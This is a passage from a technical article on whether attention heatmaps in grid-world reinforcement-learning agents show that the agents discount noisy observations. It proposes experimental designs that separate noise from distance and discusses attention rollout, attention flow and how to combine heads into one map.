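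An agent may therefore neglect a cell because it already has information about what is there. Information learned in training can have the same effect. In a study without visual noise, Beylier and colleagues trained simulated arms to press coloured buttons. Agents whose buttons stayed in place attended less to them than agents whose buttons shifted by 10 cm at random.

An agent that can predict its surroundings may drop an observation altogether. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), the agent rejects a heavily corrupted observation and acts on its prediction of the next state instead. A heatmap whose weights must sum to one cannot show this, because the whole observation loses influence at once.

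### Why the figures are not target attention weights

It is tempting to ask whether the attention weights match the table, with 0.50 for the inner ring against 0.16 for the outermost. In one classic problem that would be a fair test. If two noisy cues measure the same quantity, the best unbiased combination weights each by the inverse of its variance, and Ma and colleagues use this as their reference for models that receive a picture and a text:

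$$w_{\text{text}}=\frac{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2}{1/\sigma_{\text{text}}^2+1/\sigma_{\text{image}}^2}$$

If the image has twice the spread of the text, it gets a weight of 0.2 and the text gets 0.8. These weights are positive and sum to one, like attention weights. But the cells of a window measure different quantities, so the agent can't use a clean reading on the left in place of a noisy one on the right to tell whether the right cell holds an object.

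*Setting up for failure* (2025) treats the more general problem, in which an observer sees one cue, hears another and must judge whether they share a source. The ideal observer combines the cues according to their reliability when they are close together, and becomes less confident that they share a source as they move apart. A trained network closely matched these judgments. So networks can learn to weight cues by reliability, but in this task the weighting applies to cues that probably share a source.

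Relevance is the bigger obstacle. In a clean window every cell carries the same 0.29 bits, yet the clean agent in the 2022 experiment gave an inner cell about twelve times the weight of an outermost one. Under graded noise, an inner cell carries three times the information of an outermost one but received eleven times the weight. Something other than information therefore accounts for most of the difference in weight.

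The attention weights also sum to a fixed total, so they cannot all fall at once. If every cell had a flip probability of 0.2, an ideal observer would discount them all, and a network that did the same could leave every attention weight unchanged.

A network can discount a noisy cell without lowering its attention weight. Suppose a clean cell has an attention weight of 0.10 and a value of 1, so it contributes 0.10 to the output. With a flip probability of 0.2, it should contribute about 0.016. The network can lower the weight to 0.016, or keep the weight at 0.10 and shrink the value to 0.16. The output is the same, but the cell darkens on the heatmap only in the first case. The discounting can also happen before the attention layer. *DC-Ada* (2026), designed for teams of robots with degraded sensors, uses an adapter that can reweight the inputs before a fixed controller receives them.

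A better test, used by Ma and colleagues, is to blur the images and check whether a model then relies more on its prior expectation. They score only the direction of the shift, because its proper size depends on how well each model perceived the original images. A model that relies on its prior for more than 90% of its estimate gets no credit, since it is practically ignoring an image that is still informative.

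Both rules apply well to grid worlds. A noisy agent should be compared with an otherwise identical agent that has a clean view, and an agent that completely ignores a ring with a flip probability of 0.2 has discounted it too much. Their results also give a reason not to use scores as a substitute, since GPT-5 Mini answered the text versions perfectly but used the accompanying images inefficiently.

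### Two causes for a dark outer ring

In every noisy condition of the 2022 experiment, the noise is worst at the edge of the window. Motokawa and Sugawara wanted to imitate sensors that lose sensitivity with distance, which is realistic enough. But this is a serious flaw in a test of discounting, because noise and distance would both lower the outer weights, and no condition has them push the weights in opposite directions.

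Even without noise, agents concentrate on what is near or central. *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation* (2018) measured how strongly each pixel affected the training loss of agents in a maze, and found that for most of an episode only a thin band at the centre of the image mattered. Mott and colleagues blurred one spot of the screen at a time and recorded how much the policy changed. Their ordinary agent was most sensitive to the score and the area just in front of the player, while the agent with attention was sensitive to points along the path it was about to take. What is relevant depends on the task, and in a game about collecting nearby objects, relevance decreases with distance.

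For an ideal observer in the graded-noise game, noise should matter much more than distance. At $\gamma=0.9$, an object three steps away is worth 0.81 if it is certain, so distance reduces its value by 19%. A flip probability of 0.2 reduces it by a further 83%. The trained agents' weights show the opposite pattern, falling steeply with distance and hardly changing further under noise.

### Designs that separate noise from distance

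Each design below either removes the correlation between noise and distance or measures how useful the distant cells are. The first four predictions are about attention weights, and the last is about the number of objects collected.

| Design | If only distance sets the weights | If the agent also discounts the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same window, clean in training | Both agents' heatmaps have the same profile | The noisy agent gives the noisy cells less weight than its clean twin does |
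| Noise on one side only | Left and right get equal weight | The noisy side gets less than the clean side at the same distance |
| Noise in the inner ring only | The inner ring is as bright as in the clean twin | The inner ring is dimmer than in the clean twin |
| A random, fixed set of noisy cells | Noisy and clean cells in the same ring get equal weight | Noisy cells get less than clean cells in the same ring |
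| Clean 5 × 5 window against noisy 7 × 7 | The 7 × 7 agent chases false objects and may collect fewer | The 7 × 7 agent collects at least as many |

If a prediction in the last column of the first four rows holds, that is good evidence that noise changed the attention weights. The agent may still be discounting the noise when a prediction fails, because the discounting may happen outside those weights.

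The noisy and clean agents need windows of the same size. The 2022 experiment has this control for the 7 × 7 window, and that comparison revealed the nearly identical profiles under graded noise. The control is missing for the pure-noise ring, where the noisy agents saw 9 × 9 cells and the clean ones 7 × 7. Motokawa and Sugawara chose those sizes because both windows hold the same amount of information, which makes the pair a good control for the scores. But measuring the weight a clean ring at distance four would have drawn requires an agent with a clean 9 × 9 window.

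In a one-sided design, the flips would affect only the three columns to the right of the agent, which hold 21 cells in a 7 × 7 window. Every noisy cell then has a clean mirror image at the same distance on the left. The agents in this game move up, down, left and right without turning, so the noise stays on the same side of the window. A board's walls may favour one direction, which is a reason to give half the agents their noise on the left.

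*Inner ring.* Here the two explanations predict opposite effects. If the inner cells have a flip probability of 0.2 and the rest are clean, an object displayed next to the agent is worth about 0.17 and one displayed two steps away is worth 0.9, so an ideal observer heads for the farther one. The inner ring may still be the brightest part of the map, because walls and other agents there can cause a collision on the next move. The test for discounting is therefore whether the ring is dimmer than in the clean twin.

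*Random set.* This is probably the best of the designs, because it breaks the link with every feature of position at once, and not just with distance. The experimenter makes half the cells of each ring noisy (4, 8 and 12 in a 7 × 7 window) and keeps the same set throughout training. A partner agent gets the opposite set, so that each of the 48 cells around the agent is noisy for one partner and clean for the other. A simple measure for a scene shown to both is

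$$D=\frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\ln\frac{\alpha_i^{\text{clean}}}{\alpha_i^{\text{noisy}}}$$

$D$ is 0 if noise has no effect on the weights and $\ln 2$, or 0.69, if a noisy cell typically gets half the weight of a clean one. For a single head, the softmax denominators cancel because each agent contributes 24 clean and 24 noisy cells. The set of noisy cells has to stay fixed because a network like DA3-X could not learn which cells to discount if they changed at every step.

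An agent that ignored the outermost ring of its 7 × 7 window would in effect have a 5 × 5 window. A perfect learner should therefore do at least as well with a 7 × 7 window whose outermost ring is noisy as with a clean 5 × 5 window. This is worth checking because both agents collected fewer objects in the noisy-edge condition, where the flip probability in that ring was 0.2. DA3-IQN fell from 239.86 objects without noise to 178.90, and DA3-DQN fell from 232.12 to 185.19.

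The agents with a noisy edge may have done worse simply because they lost good information about the third ring, or because they followed false objects that they should have distrusted. A useful comparison would be agents with a clean 5 × 5 view, which excludes the third ring. If those agents collected about 170 objects, the noisy ring would still have been helpful, but if they collected 210, it would have been harmful, whatever the heatmap looked like. The 2022 experiment had no 5 × 5 agents.

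### Noise that belongs to the place

Another way to break the link is to make noise depend on a cell's position in the world instead of its position in the agent's window. *Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026) uses a grid world of 23 × 7 cells in which each cell has a fixed average value and every reading adds fresh Gaussian noise. The standard deviation of the noise falls steadily from the left edge to the right, from 0.60 to 0.03 in the first stage of training and from 0.20 to 0.10 in the second. The agent sees only its eight neighbours, all in the inner ring, so noise can't vary with distance in rings.

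The experiment does not measure attention over the view, though. A gate multiplies each of 16 internal features by its own factor, and the factors don't sum to one. Each feature can mix all eight cells, so a larger factor doesn't show which cell gained influence. Pae asked how an agent's history changes its perception. After a period of disturbed observations, five of the 16 factors had shifted in a consistent direction across 30 runs. The agent learns by predicting its next observation and gets no external reward, so relevance to collecting objects doesn't apply. Within a single view, the standard deviation of the noise changes by only about 0.05 from the left column to the right in the first stage, and by about 0.01 in the second.

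A sharper version would make half of the object-collecting game noisy and leave the other half clean. As an agent crosses the border, a given cell of its window switches between clean and noisy while staying the same distance from the agent. If distance alone sets the weights, the map should stay the same, but if the agent discounts noise, the dark area should move with the noisy half.

DA3-X could not pass this test by attending to particular places, because its query is fixed. DA6-X could if it received the agent's own position on the board. A deeper network might pass without that input by detecting that 23% of cells in the noisy half show an object, compared with 5% in the clean half.

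In worlds like this, an agent can also respond to noise by going elsewhere. Rangarajan and Rao put heavy noise in one of five rooms, so that the agent often misread its location there. Once the noise passed a threshold, the agent took a longer route around that room to reach its goal. The agent was given the noise level in advance and has no attention layer, so the detour is not evidence about heatmaps. But detours make heatmaps harder to compare, because agents with noisy observations and agents with clean ones may end up in different places and see different things. A comparison should therefore use one fixed set of scenes for all agents, as Beylier and colleagues did.

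### Recent policies with misplaced or well-placed noise

Some recent systems repeat the flaw of the 2022 experiment in another form. *TaskSense* (2026) trains simulated bodies with a learned attention map of 8 × 8 regions and replaces the background with a new random video frame at every step. The background never matters for the task, so low attention to it may mean that the agent found it unreliable or merely useless. In *Towards Robust Multi-UAV Collaboration* (2025), a drone combines its own clean data with noisy data from other drones, so the data's reliability coincides with its source. The fusion network also learns by removing artificial noise from images, not from reward.

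*VISTA* (2026) comes closer to a separation. It trains a group of sensors to track objects in space. The two sensor types respond differently to range, and their response curves cross at 1,900 km, so distance alone doesn't determine how good a sensor is. The policy receives a learned label for each sensor's type. Swapping the two labels in the trained policy, and changing nothing else, raised the average uncertainty about the tracked objects from 0.464 to 0.816 km, or by 76%. The policy evidently relies on the labels to distinguish the sensor types. In a grid world, the position embedding could serve as such a label. But the 76% is a change in tracking uncertainty, and it may or may not have come through the attention weights.

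The clearest example of weights that follow reliability is a driving policy. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined a camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They damaged the data with random and elliptical masks, positioned independently of what was on the road. As the damage to the LiDAR data rose from 0 to 90%, the average weight on LiDAR features fell from 0.25 to 0.01, and the average weight on camera features rose from 0.50 to 0.69.

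But Tao and colleagues built this behaviour in. They trained the network to estimate the damage from masks they had made, and a fixed formula turns more estimated damage into less weight. The system learns to drive by imitating an expert, without any reward. When they damaged both sensors, the weight on the camera kept rising even as its data got worse, because the two sensors share a fixed total weight and the LiDAR was being discounted faster. The same could happen in other heatmaps, including to the inner ring under graded noise.

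In *Sensing Which Modality Matters*, Yang, Romeres and colleagues (2026) varied damage and relevance separately, as a grid-world test needs to. Their robots have a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and the researchers rated each camera's relevance by how much of the task's objects it could see. They then covered large parts of either the useless images or all the images except the useful one. When a robot was only navigating, its wrist cameras saw no task objects, so an ideal agent would have ignored them, but covering those two images cut the success rate from 42.3% to 15.5%. In tasks where the robot handled objects, covering one useless camera's image cut the success rate from 12.5% to 9.4%.

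These policies learned from demonstrations, and the study measured actions, not attention. Yang and colleagues blame accidental regularities in the demonstrations, such as how the floor looks on the right route, and warn that learned attention can pick up the same regularities. Further training that penalised any response to damage in a useless camera raised the navigation figure from 15.5% to 37.3%.

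## Extracting the map: which weights to read, and when a low weight limits influence

Placing the noise well doesn't help if the heatmap shows the wrong attention weights. A 7 × 7 window and a read-out token make 50 tokens. Each token attends to all 50, so one head in one layer produces a 50 × 50 table of 2,500 weights. Each row contains the weights that one token assigns to all 50 tokens, and these sum to one. A heatmap of the window uses only 49 of these weights.

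### Choosing the row

Working backwards from the action shows which weights to read. In DA3-X, only the read-out token's final state goes on to the Q-values, so the relevant weights are in that token's row. The row has 50 entries, one for each cell and one for the read-out token itself. Dropping the token's weight on itself leaves 49, which go back into a 7 × 7 grid in the order the network lined up the cells. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2025) follows the same steps for image classifiers, but combines the weights with the value vectors first.

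Motokawa and Sugawara don't say which row of attention weights they plotted. They argue that the saliency vector alone represents the encoder's output, so its mapping to the observation shows where the agent focuses. This implies that they plotted the read-out token's row. Anyone who repeats the experiment should state which weights they plotted, because averaging over all the rows, a plausible alternative, gives a very different map.

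Suppose the read-out token gives an outermost cell a weight of 0.0005, while each of the 49 cell tokens gives it 0.02, an even share. The average over the 50 rows is

$$\frac{0.0005+49\times 0.02}{50}=0.0196$$

and a cell that the read-out token practically leaves out looks perfectly ordinary. In a one-layer network the other 49 rows have no effect on the action at all. They only update cell tokens that the network then throws away. Training doesn't even shape these rows for a purpose of their own, since the corrections reach the query matrix only through the read-out token's query. The cells' queries are by-products of a matrix that training adjusted for something else.

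The read-out token's weight on itself is worth reporting before it is dropped from the map, because the cells share only the remaining weight. Maps rescaled to sum to one can look identical whether this self-weight is 0.9 or 0.1, although the cells have a ninth as much total weight in the first case. The self-weight is also the only place in the attention weights where an agent could discount its whole view at once, by moving weight from all the cells to the read-out token.

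Motokawa and Sugawara don't report the total weight outside the three rings around the agent, but we can estimate it from their ring averages. Under graded noise, the weights in the rings add up to 24 × 0.006 + 16 × 0.018 + 8 × 0.066, or 0.96. That leaves about 0.04 for the agent's own cell and the read-out token together, compared with about 0.11 in the clean heatmap. Unless Motokawa and Sugawara rescaled the weights before printing them, the agent did not respond to graded noise by withdrawing weight from the view as a whole.

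### Why a low weight limits influence in one layer

DA3-X is close to the best case for inferring influence from an attention map. It has one attention layer, each token starts from a single cell, and only the read-out token goes on to the Q-values. A cell can therefore affect the Q-values only through its value, which goes into the mixture, and its key, which helps set the weights.

Call the head's output $o=\sum_j\alpha_j v_j$ and the cell's score $s_i=q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k}$. A small change in what the cell holds changes its value by $\delta v_i$ and its score by $\delta s_i$. In a softmax, the higher score raises the cell's own weight by $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,\delta s_i$ and lowers every other weight $\alpha_j$ by $\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\delta s_i$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

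$$\delta o=\alpha_i\bigl[\delta v_i+\delta s_i\,(v_i-o)\bigr]$$

The attention weight multiplies the effect of a change in the cell along both routes. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, prove the corresponding result for a one-layer text classifier with several heads and a linear output. DA3-X has more layers after the attention, but the cell affects them only through the heads' outputs. So a weight near zero makes the Q-values insensitive to small changes in that cell, unless the later layers amplify those changes enormously.

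For example, suppose the value is 1 for an object and 0 for an empty cell, and the output is 0.5. If a small change in an empty cell raises both its value and its score by 0.1, the bracket is 0.1 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5), or 0.05. With a weight of 0.066, the average for the inner ring under graded noise, the output changes by 0.0033. With a weight of 0.0005, it changes by 0.000025, which is 132 times less.

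If the score had risen by 0.2 instead, the two terms would have cancelled, and the cell would have had no effect at any weight. So a low weight limits a cell's influence, but a cell with a high weight may still have none. Lopardo and colleagues point out that a later layer can cancel a token's value, however much attention the token gets. In one of their examples, from a model that judges the sentiment of reviews, the attention weights rank "popular" as the most important word, but none of the gradient or perturbation methods do.

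A low weight limits how far noise can shift the Q-value estimates, but not necessarily how often it changes the agent's action. If two actions have nearly equal Q-values, even a tiny shift can reverse their ranking.

### An object can raise its own weight

The derivation assumed a small change, but a flip is a large one and may change the cell's score a great deal. If the score rises by $\Delta$ and the other tokens stay as they are, the new weight is

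$$\alpha_i'=\frac{\alpha_i\,e^{\Delta}}{1-\alpha_i+\alpha_i\,e^{\Delta}}$$

For a cell that starts at 0.0005, this gives the following weights:

| Rise in score | New weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0014 |
| 2 | 0.0037 |
| 3 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.069 |
| 7 | 0.35 |

In the four-cell example near the start, an object scored 2 higher than an empty cell in the same ring. An increase of 2 would leave the weight below 0.004, but an increase of 5 would raise it from almost zero to about 0.07, slightly more than an average inner cell gets under graded noise. A map drawn while a cell is empty therefore doesn't show that the agent would ignore an object there.

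The exact change in the output makes plain what a researcher has to know. If $r$ is the average value of all the other tokens, using their weights rescaled to sum to one, and $v_i'$ is the cell's new value, then

$$o'-o=\alpha_i'\,(v_i'-r)-\alpha_i\,(v_i-r)$$

The weights before and after the flip both appear. Lopardo and colleagues reach a similar result for LIME, a method that explains a prediction by replacing random words with a placeholder and fitting a simple linear model to the outcomes. For long texts, the importance LIME assigns to a word in their classifier depends on the word's weight times its value, minus the same product for the placeholder. They conclude that the choice of placeholder needs care.

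In an experiment by Mott and colleagues, a trained agent did what the formula allows. They pasted a fish into the picture of the game Seaquest, coming from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The shot could not destroy the fish, which existed only in the picture, so the agent turned back and fired again. An attention map of the same frame without the fish would not have shown that the agent would respond this way.

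This matters for the 2022 heatmaps because, at an object density of 5%, the ring of 24 outermost cells in a clean 7 × 7 window holds 1.2 objects on average. The ring's average weight therefore mostly describes cells without an object and is poor evidence about what the agent would do if one appeared.

The pure-noise ring, by contrast, is full of false objects, agents and walls. Each of a cell's three entries is a coin flip, so all eight possible patterns are equally likely. On average, 16 of the 32 cells show a false object and only 4 show nothing, yet almost all of the 32 cells have weights that round to 0.000. These low weights are much stronger evidence than the same weights over an empty ring would be, because they cover cells with false contents as well as empty ones. If a cell's weight stays below 0.0005 whichever pattern it holds, both terms in the formula are tiny and a flip can hardly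 change the output.

One map shows only one pattern for each cell. But a complete check of DA3-X doesn't need any scenes, because each head has only 8 × 81 = 648 fixed scores for the 9 × 9 window, and anyone with the trained network can compute them all. Eight heatmaps of these scores, one for each pattern, would show whether some kind of object at the edge could still draw attention.

### What weakens the link in other networks

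The derivation relied on each token holding one cell. This is true of DA3-X because its convolution, a small filter that slides over the input, covers a single cell. Many other networks use larger filters that blend neighbouring parts of the image before the attention layer. With a 3 × 3 filter that moves one cell at a time, the content of an outermost cell would also enter tokens centred on the next ring. The outermost ring of the map could then be dark while the content of those cells still reached the action through bright tokens further in.

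Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, describe this problem for agents that play Atari games. Overlapping filters shift the map relative to the picture and put one object into several tokens. Non-overlapping filters keep everything in place, but the agent learns less efficiently. They compromise by using non-overlapping filters up to the attention layer and overlapping filters after it.

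The blending can be large. Judging by the filter sizes in Mott and colleagues' agent, neighbouring locations on its attention map are 8 pixels apart, while each location draws on a patch of the current frame about 36 pixels wide. A pixel can therefore contribute to around 20 locations.

That agent also has two kinds of memory, one before the attention layer and one after it. Because of the first, a location may hold traces of earlier frames. The second carries information from step to step, so an object that gets no weight now may still influence the agent if it got a lot of weight a moment ago. A map of a single time step can't show this.

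Even in one layer, attention weights can be misleading when the value vectors differ greatly in length. A cell with a weight of 0.0005 contributes as much as a cell with a weight of 0.05 if its value vector is 100 times as long, which is a reason to account for length when drawing the map.

Nearly every transformer layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so the old content survives through this residual path. This is harmless in a one-layer network, because the read-out token starts with no information from the cells. With more layers, the read-out token can collect information from a cell early on and keep it to the end, which a map of the last layer alone would miss. Liao and colleagues deal with this by adding up the maps of all the layers.

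But adding them up doesn't solve the hardest problem with several layers, which is that the cell tokens also attend to each other. After the first layer, a token that started as an inner cell may mostly hold content from the outermost ring, so the rows that were irrelevant in a one-layer network now matter.

### Rollout and flow: a two-layer example

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing the weights back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of content that one token passes to another. It averages the heads in each layer, gives the residual path a fixed half of the total, and multiplies the layers together:

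$$\tilde A_l=\tfrac12 I+\tfrac12 A_l,\qquad R=\tilde A_L\,\tilde A_{L-1}\cdots\tilde A_1$$

where $A_l$ is the table of attention weights in layer $l$ and the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual path. The read-out token's row of $R$ is the new map.

Consider a network with only a read-out token, an inner cell and an outermost cell. Its weights are as follows. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can come close.)

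| Layer and attending token | To read-out | To inner cell | To outermost cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, read-out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Layer 1, inner cell | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, outermost cell | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, read-out | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The read-out token gives the outermost cell no weight in either layer, so that cell is dark in both of the token's maps and in their sum. But the inner cell takes most of its content from the outermost cell in layer 1 and passes it to the read-out token in layer 2.

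Mixing in the residual path gives the read-out token the row (0.6, 0.4, 0) in layer 2 and (0.7, 0.3, 0) in layer 1. It gives the inner cell the row (0, 0.6, 0.4) in layer 1. The outermost cell reaches the final read-out only through the inner cell, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The inner cell reaches it by two routes, with a total weight of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42.

Attention flow uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the read-out token at the end, so a route carries only as much as its narrowest pipe allows. The outermost cell gets 0.4, and the inner cell gets 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.

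| Input | Weight in layer 2 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-out token | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Inner cell | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Outermost cell | 0 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

The flows add up to 1.7 because each is calculated separately, with the full capacity of every connection available. In a one-layer network like DA3-X, rollout only halves every cell's weight and leaves the pattern unchanged, so there is no reason to use it.

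Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, ranked the words by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the one from each kind of map. Across 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation for the last layer was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

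The raw weights of the *first* layer reached 0.69 on their own. In that layer each token still stands for its own word, so much of the gain may come from avoiding the mixed-up tokens of the later layers. On a second model, which judged sentiment, all three maps agreed poorly with gradients: 0.09 for the last layer's raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because of the many simplifying assumptions.

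### What later work found

Rollout remains popular, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists it as one of two standard attribution methods for transformers. Rollout's weakest assumption is probably that the residual path always contributes half. If attention contributes a share $\lambda$, the outermost cell in the example gets $0.64\lambda^2$, which is 0.16 for $\lambda = 0.5$, 0.64 for $\lambda = 1$ (no residual path), and about 0.006 for $\lambda = 0.1$. The same weights can therefore support very different conclusions about the noisy cell.

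In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) estimated this share for each layer from the sizes of the two contributions as the network ran. They compared the resulting rollout with the measured influence of words at each position, across 30 combinations of language model and dataset. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, against 0.62 for a rollout that left out the residual path, and the improvement over the fixed half was about as large. This is good evidence that one half is the wrong share to assume, but it doesn't show that a corrected rollout is accurate for a single scene, because the profiles are averages over many texts.

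Rollout also leaves out the values and all the processing between attention layers. In the example, rollout might count 40% of the inner cell's token as outermost content, even though the value matrix of layer 2 discards that part. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, states this limitation and gives an extreme case. If two tokens attend only to each other, rollout treats each as half itself and half the other, so they become indistinguishable. A real network can keep them distinct by using its values to write the incoming content into different components.

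*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its comparisons because it was so slow. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that flow's computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so going from a 7 × 7 to a 9 × 9 window would require about seven times as much computation.

Shapley values do not give flow the firm theoretical basis that was hoped for. A Shapley value is a measure from game theory that divides a result fairly among those who contributed, and *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) states that an input's flow is its Shapley value. But the paper defines the worth of a group of inputs as the sum of their separate flows, so each input's Shapley value must equal its flow, whatever the model does.

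If all the inputs share the pipes instead, the solution may not be unique, as Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) point out in *Generalized Attention Flow*. In the two-layer example, at most 1 can leave the read-out token, and 0.4 of that goes through the inner cell's token. That 0.4 can be split in any way between the inner cell and the outermost cell without changing the total, so the outermost cell's share can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add a penalty term that selects a single solution.

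They also compared the methods on five collections of texts. They masked between 10% and 90% of the words, starting with those a method ranked highest, and measured how far the model's confidence fell. A larger fall means the method found words that mattered more. For the last column of this table, they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight changes the output, and kept only the positive results.

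| Texts | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow | Flow with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Rollout did worse than the raw weights on four of the five, so tracing weights through the layers doesn't guarantee a better map. Adding gradients helped every time, presumably because they reflect how the network uses the content after weighting it.

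Rollout fared better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, where Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied a 12-layer transformer that classifies defects on silicon wafers. They set the pixels that a map ranked highest to zero and measured the model's remaining confidence, so lower scores are better. Rollout scored 0.211, while a gradient-based map called Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three other types of image model. A third method, which masks random parts of the image and doesn't use the network's internals, scored about 0.1 on all four models, better than either rollout or Grad-CAM. This suggests that the gap between rollout and Grad-CAM came from the maps and not from the models.

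But the ranking reversed when Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero. The choice of replacement matters even more in a grid world, where zero already means that a cell is empty. Setting an empty cell to zero changes nothing, so this test can't show how the agent would respond to a false object there.

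## Combining several heads into one map

DA3-X has four heads, so it produces four heatmaps for each scene, but Motokawa and Sugawara published only the mean of the four. They expected each head to pick up a different type of input, which is a good reason to be careful about averaging the heatmaps.

Let $\alpha_i^h$ be the weight that head $h$ gives to cell $i$, and $H$ the number of heads. The mean map is

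$$\bar\alpha_i=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_i^h$$

Suppose head 1 gives cell A a weight of 0.20 and the other three heads give it almost none, while all four give cell B 0.05. Both cells have a mean of 0.05 and get the same colour, even though head 1 gives cell A ten times the even share of 0.02 and no head gives cell B more than two and a half times that share.

### Mean, maximum and minimum

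The mean is popular because it's simple and its weights still sum to one, so a reader can compare them with the even share. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), for example, averages all 12 heads in each layer of an image model before applying rollout. But the mean can show a pattern that no head has. In *AGPF* (2026), an image model reads from feature maps at several resolutions. One head puts 71% of its weight on one map, and another puts 57% on a different one. The paper concludes that the average "summarizes several distinct retrieval patterns".

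The maximum over heads gives 0.20 for cell A and 0.05 for cell B, so it highlights cells that at least one head attends to strongly. The minimum gives 0 and 0.05, so it highlights cells that every head attends to. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) also considers the median, which is robust to outliers. That robustness is a disadvantage here because the head that attends to cell A is an outlier, so the median would hide it.

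A maximum map is harder to read than a mean map. Its values can add up to more than one, and they tend to rise with the number of heads, so the even share is no longer a useful baseline. It also looks sharper. *$A^2$* (2026) combined the 24 heads in the last layer of a large image model in three ways, and used each map to choose which part of a picture a second model should classify:

| Combination | Weight on the top 10% of patches | Accuracy |
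|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 24 heads | 50% | 86.3% |
| Maximum | 58% | 85.0% |
| Mean of the 6 most concentrated heads | 72% | 85.7% |

All the maps came from the same network. Their concentration varied a lot, but accuracy barely changed. A reader who compares one paper's mean map with another's maximum map could easily mistake a difference in concentration for a difference between the agents.

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, trace each head through the layers separately before combining them. They set each weight to 1 if it lies far enough above that head's average and to 0 otherwise, then add up the results, weighting each head by its largest value. They argue that heads with nearly flat maps would otherwise dilute the strong ones. On photographs of Mexican buildings, their maps correlated slightly better than rollout with where people had looked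 (0.45 against 0.41, with a spread of 0.17 around each). But the method is badly suited to measuring discounting, which depends on differences between low weights that the threshold erases.

Rescaling heads before averaging them can also distort the map. Suppose one head gives 0.9 of its attention to the read-out token and 0.1 to a noisy ring, and another gives all of its attention to the clean cells. If a researcher removes the read-out token's share and rescales each head before averaging, the noisy ring gets 50% of the map. If the researcher averages first and then rescales, the ring gets 9%. Averaging first is better because the first head gives little attention to any cell. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) similarly weights each head by how strongly that head attends to the image, to reduce the effect of noisy heads.

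### What a low mean guarantees

Attention weights can't be negative, so a large weight in one head can't cancel against another head. The four weights on a cell add up to four times their mean, and none of them can be larger than that sum:

$$0\le\alpha_i^h\le\sum_{g=1}^{H}\alpha_i^g=H\,\bar\alpha_i$$

If a cell's mean weight is near zero, every head's weight on it must be near zero too. In the heatmap for the pure-noise ring, averaging has not hidden a head that attends to the noise. Almost all the outermost means are below 0.0005, so no head can give any of those cells more than 0.002. That is a sixth of what each cell would get if a head spread its weight evenly over the 9 × 9 window. If all 32 cells are below 0.0005, no head can put more than 6.4% of its weight on the whole ring, compared with 39% under an even spread.

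This guarantee is much weaker for cells that an agent may only partly discount. Under graded noise, the outermost weights average 0.006, so one head could give each of these cells 0.024, more than the even share of 0.02, if the other three gave them none. That head would put 58% of its weight on the noisiest ring, and the mean map would look the same as it does now.

The clean agent's outermost ring also averages 0.006. But the similar profiles of the two maps are weaker evidence than they seem that noise did not change the weights. Four heads in the clean agent might each give an outermost cell 0.006, while in the noisy agent one head gives it 0.024 and the other three give it nothing, or the reverse. The published maps don't show whether training under noise rearranged the heads in this way.

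Averaging heads can also make an agent appear to use a cell more than it does. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer in which only one token of each input is relevant. When the layer has more heads than it needs, the surplus heads put their weight on irrelevant tokens, because each head's softmax weights must sum to one. (A softmax variant without this constraint reduces the problem.) Suppose three surplus heads spread their weight evenly over a 7 × 7 window and the only useful head gives a noisy cell no weight. The mean weight on that cell is 0.015, compared with 0.020 for an even spread, so the cell looks barely discounted although the agent ignores it.

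The bound also loosens as heads are added. A mean of 0.0005 over 56 heads would let one head give a cell 0.028.

High means are similarly ambiguous. In the experiment with wandering agents, one agent always gave the cell just above it a mean weight of 0.099 to 0.118, a pattern that Motokawa and Sugawara mention but don't analyse. One head could be giving that cell about 0.4 to 0.47 of its weight in every scene, or all four could be giving it about 0.1. In the heatmap for the noisy edge, by contrast, one neighbouring cell has a mean of 0.265. A single head can add at most 0.25 to a mean of four, so at least two heads must have attended to that cell.

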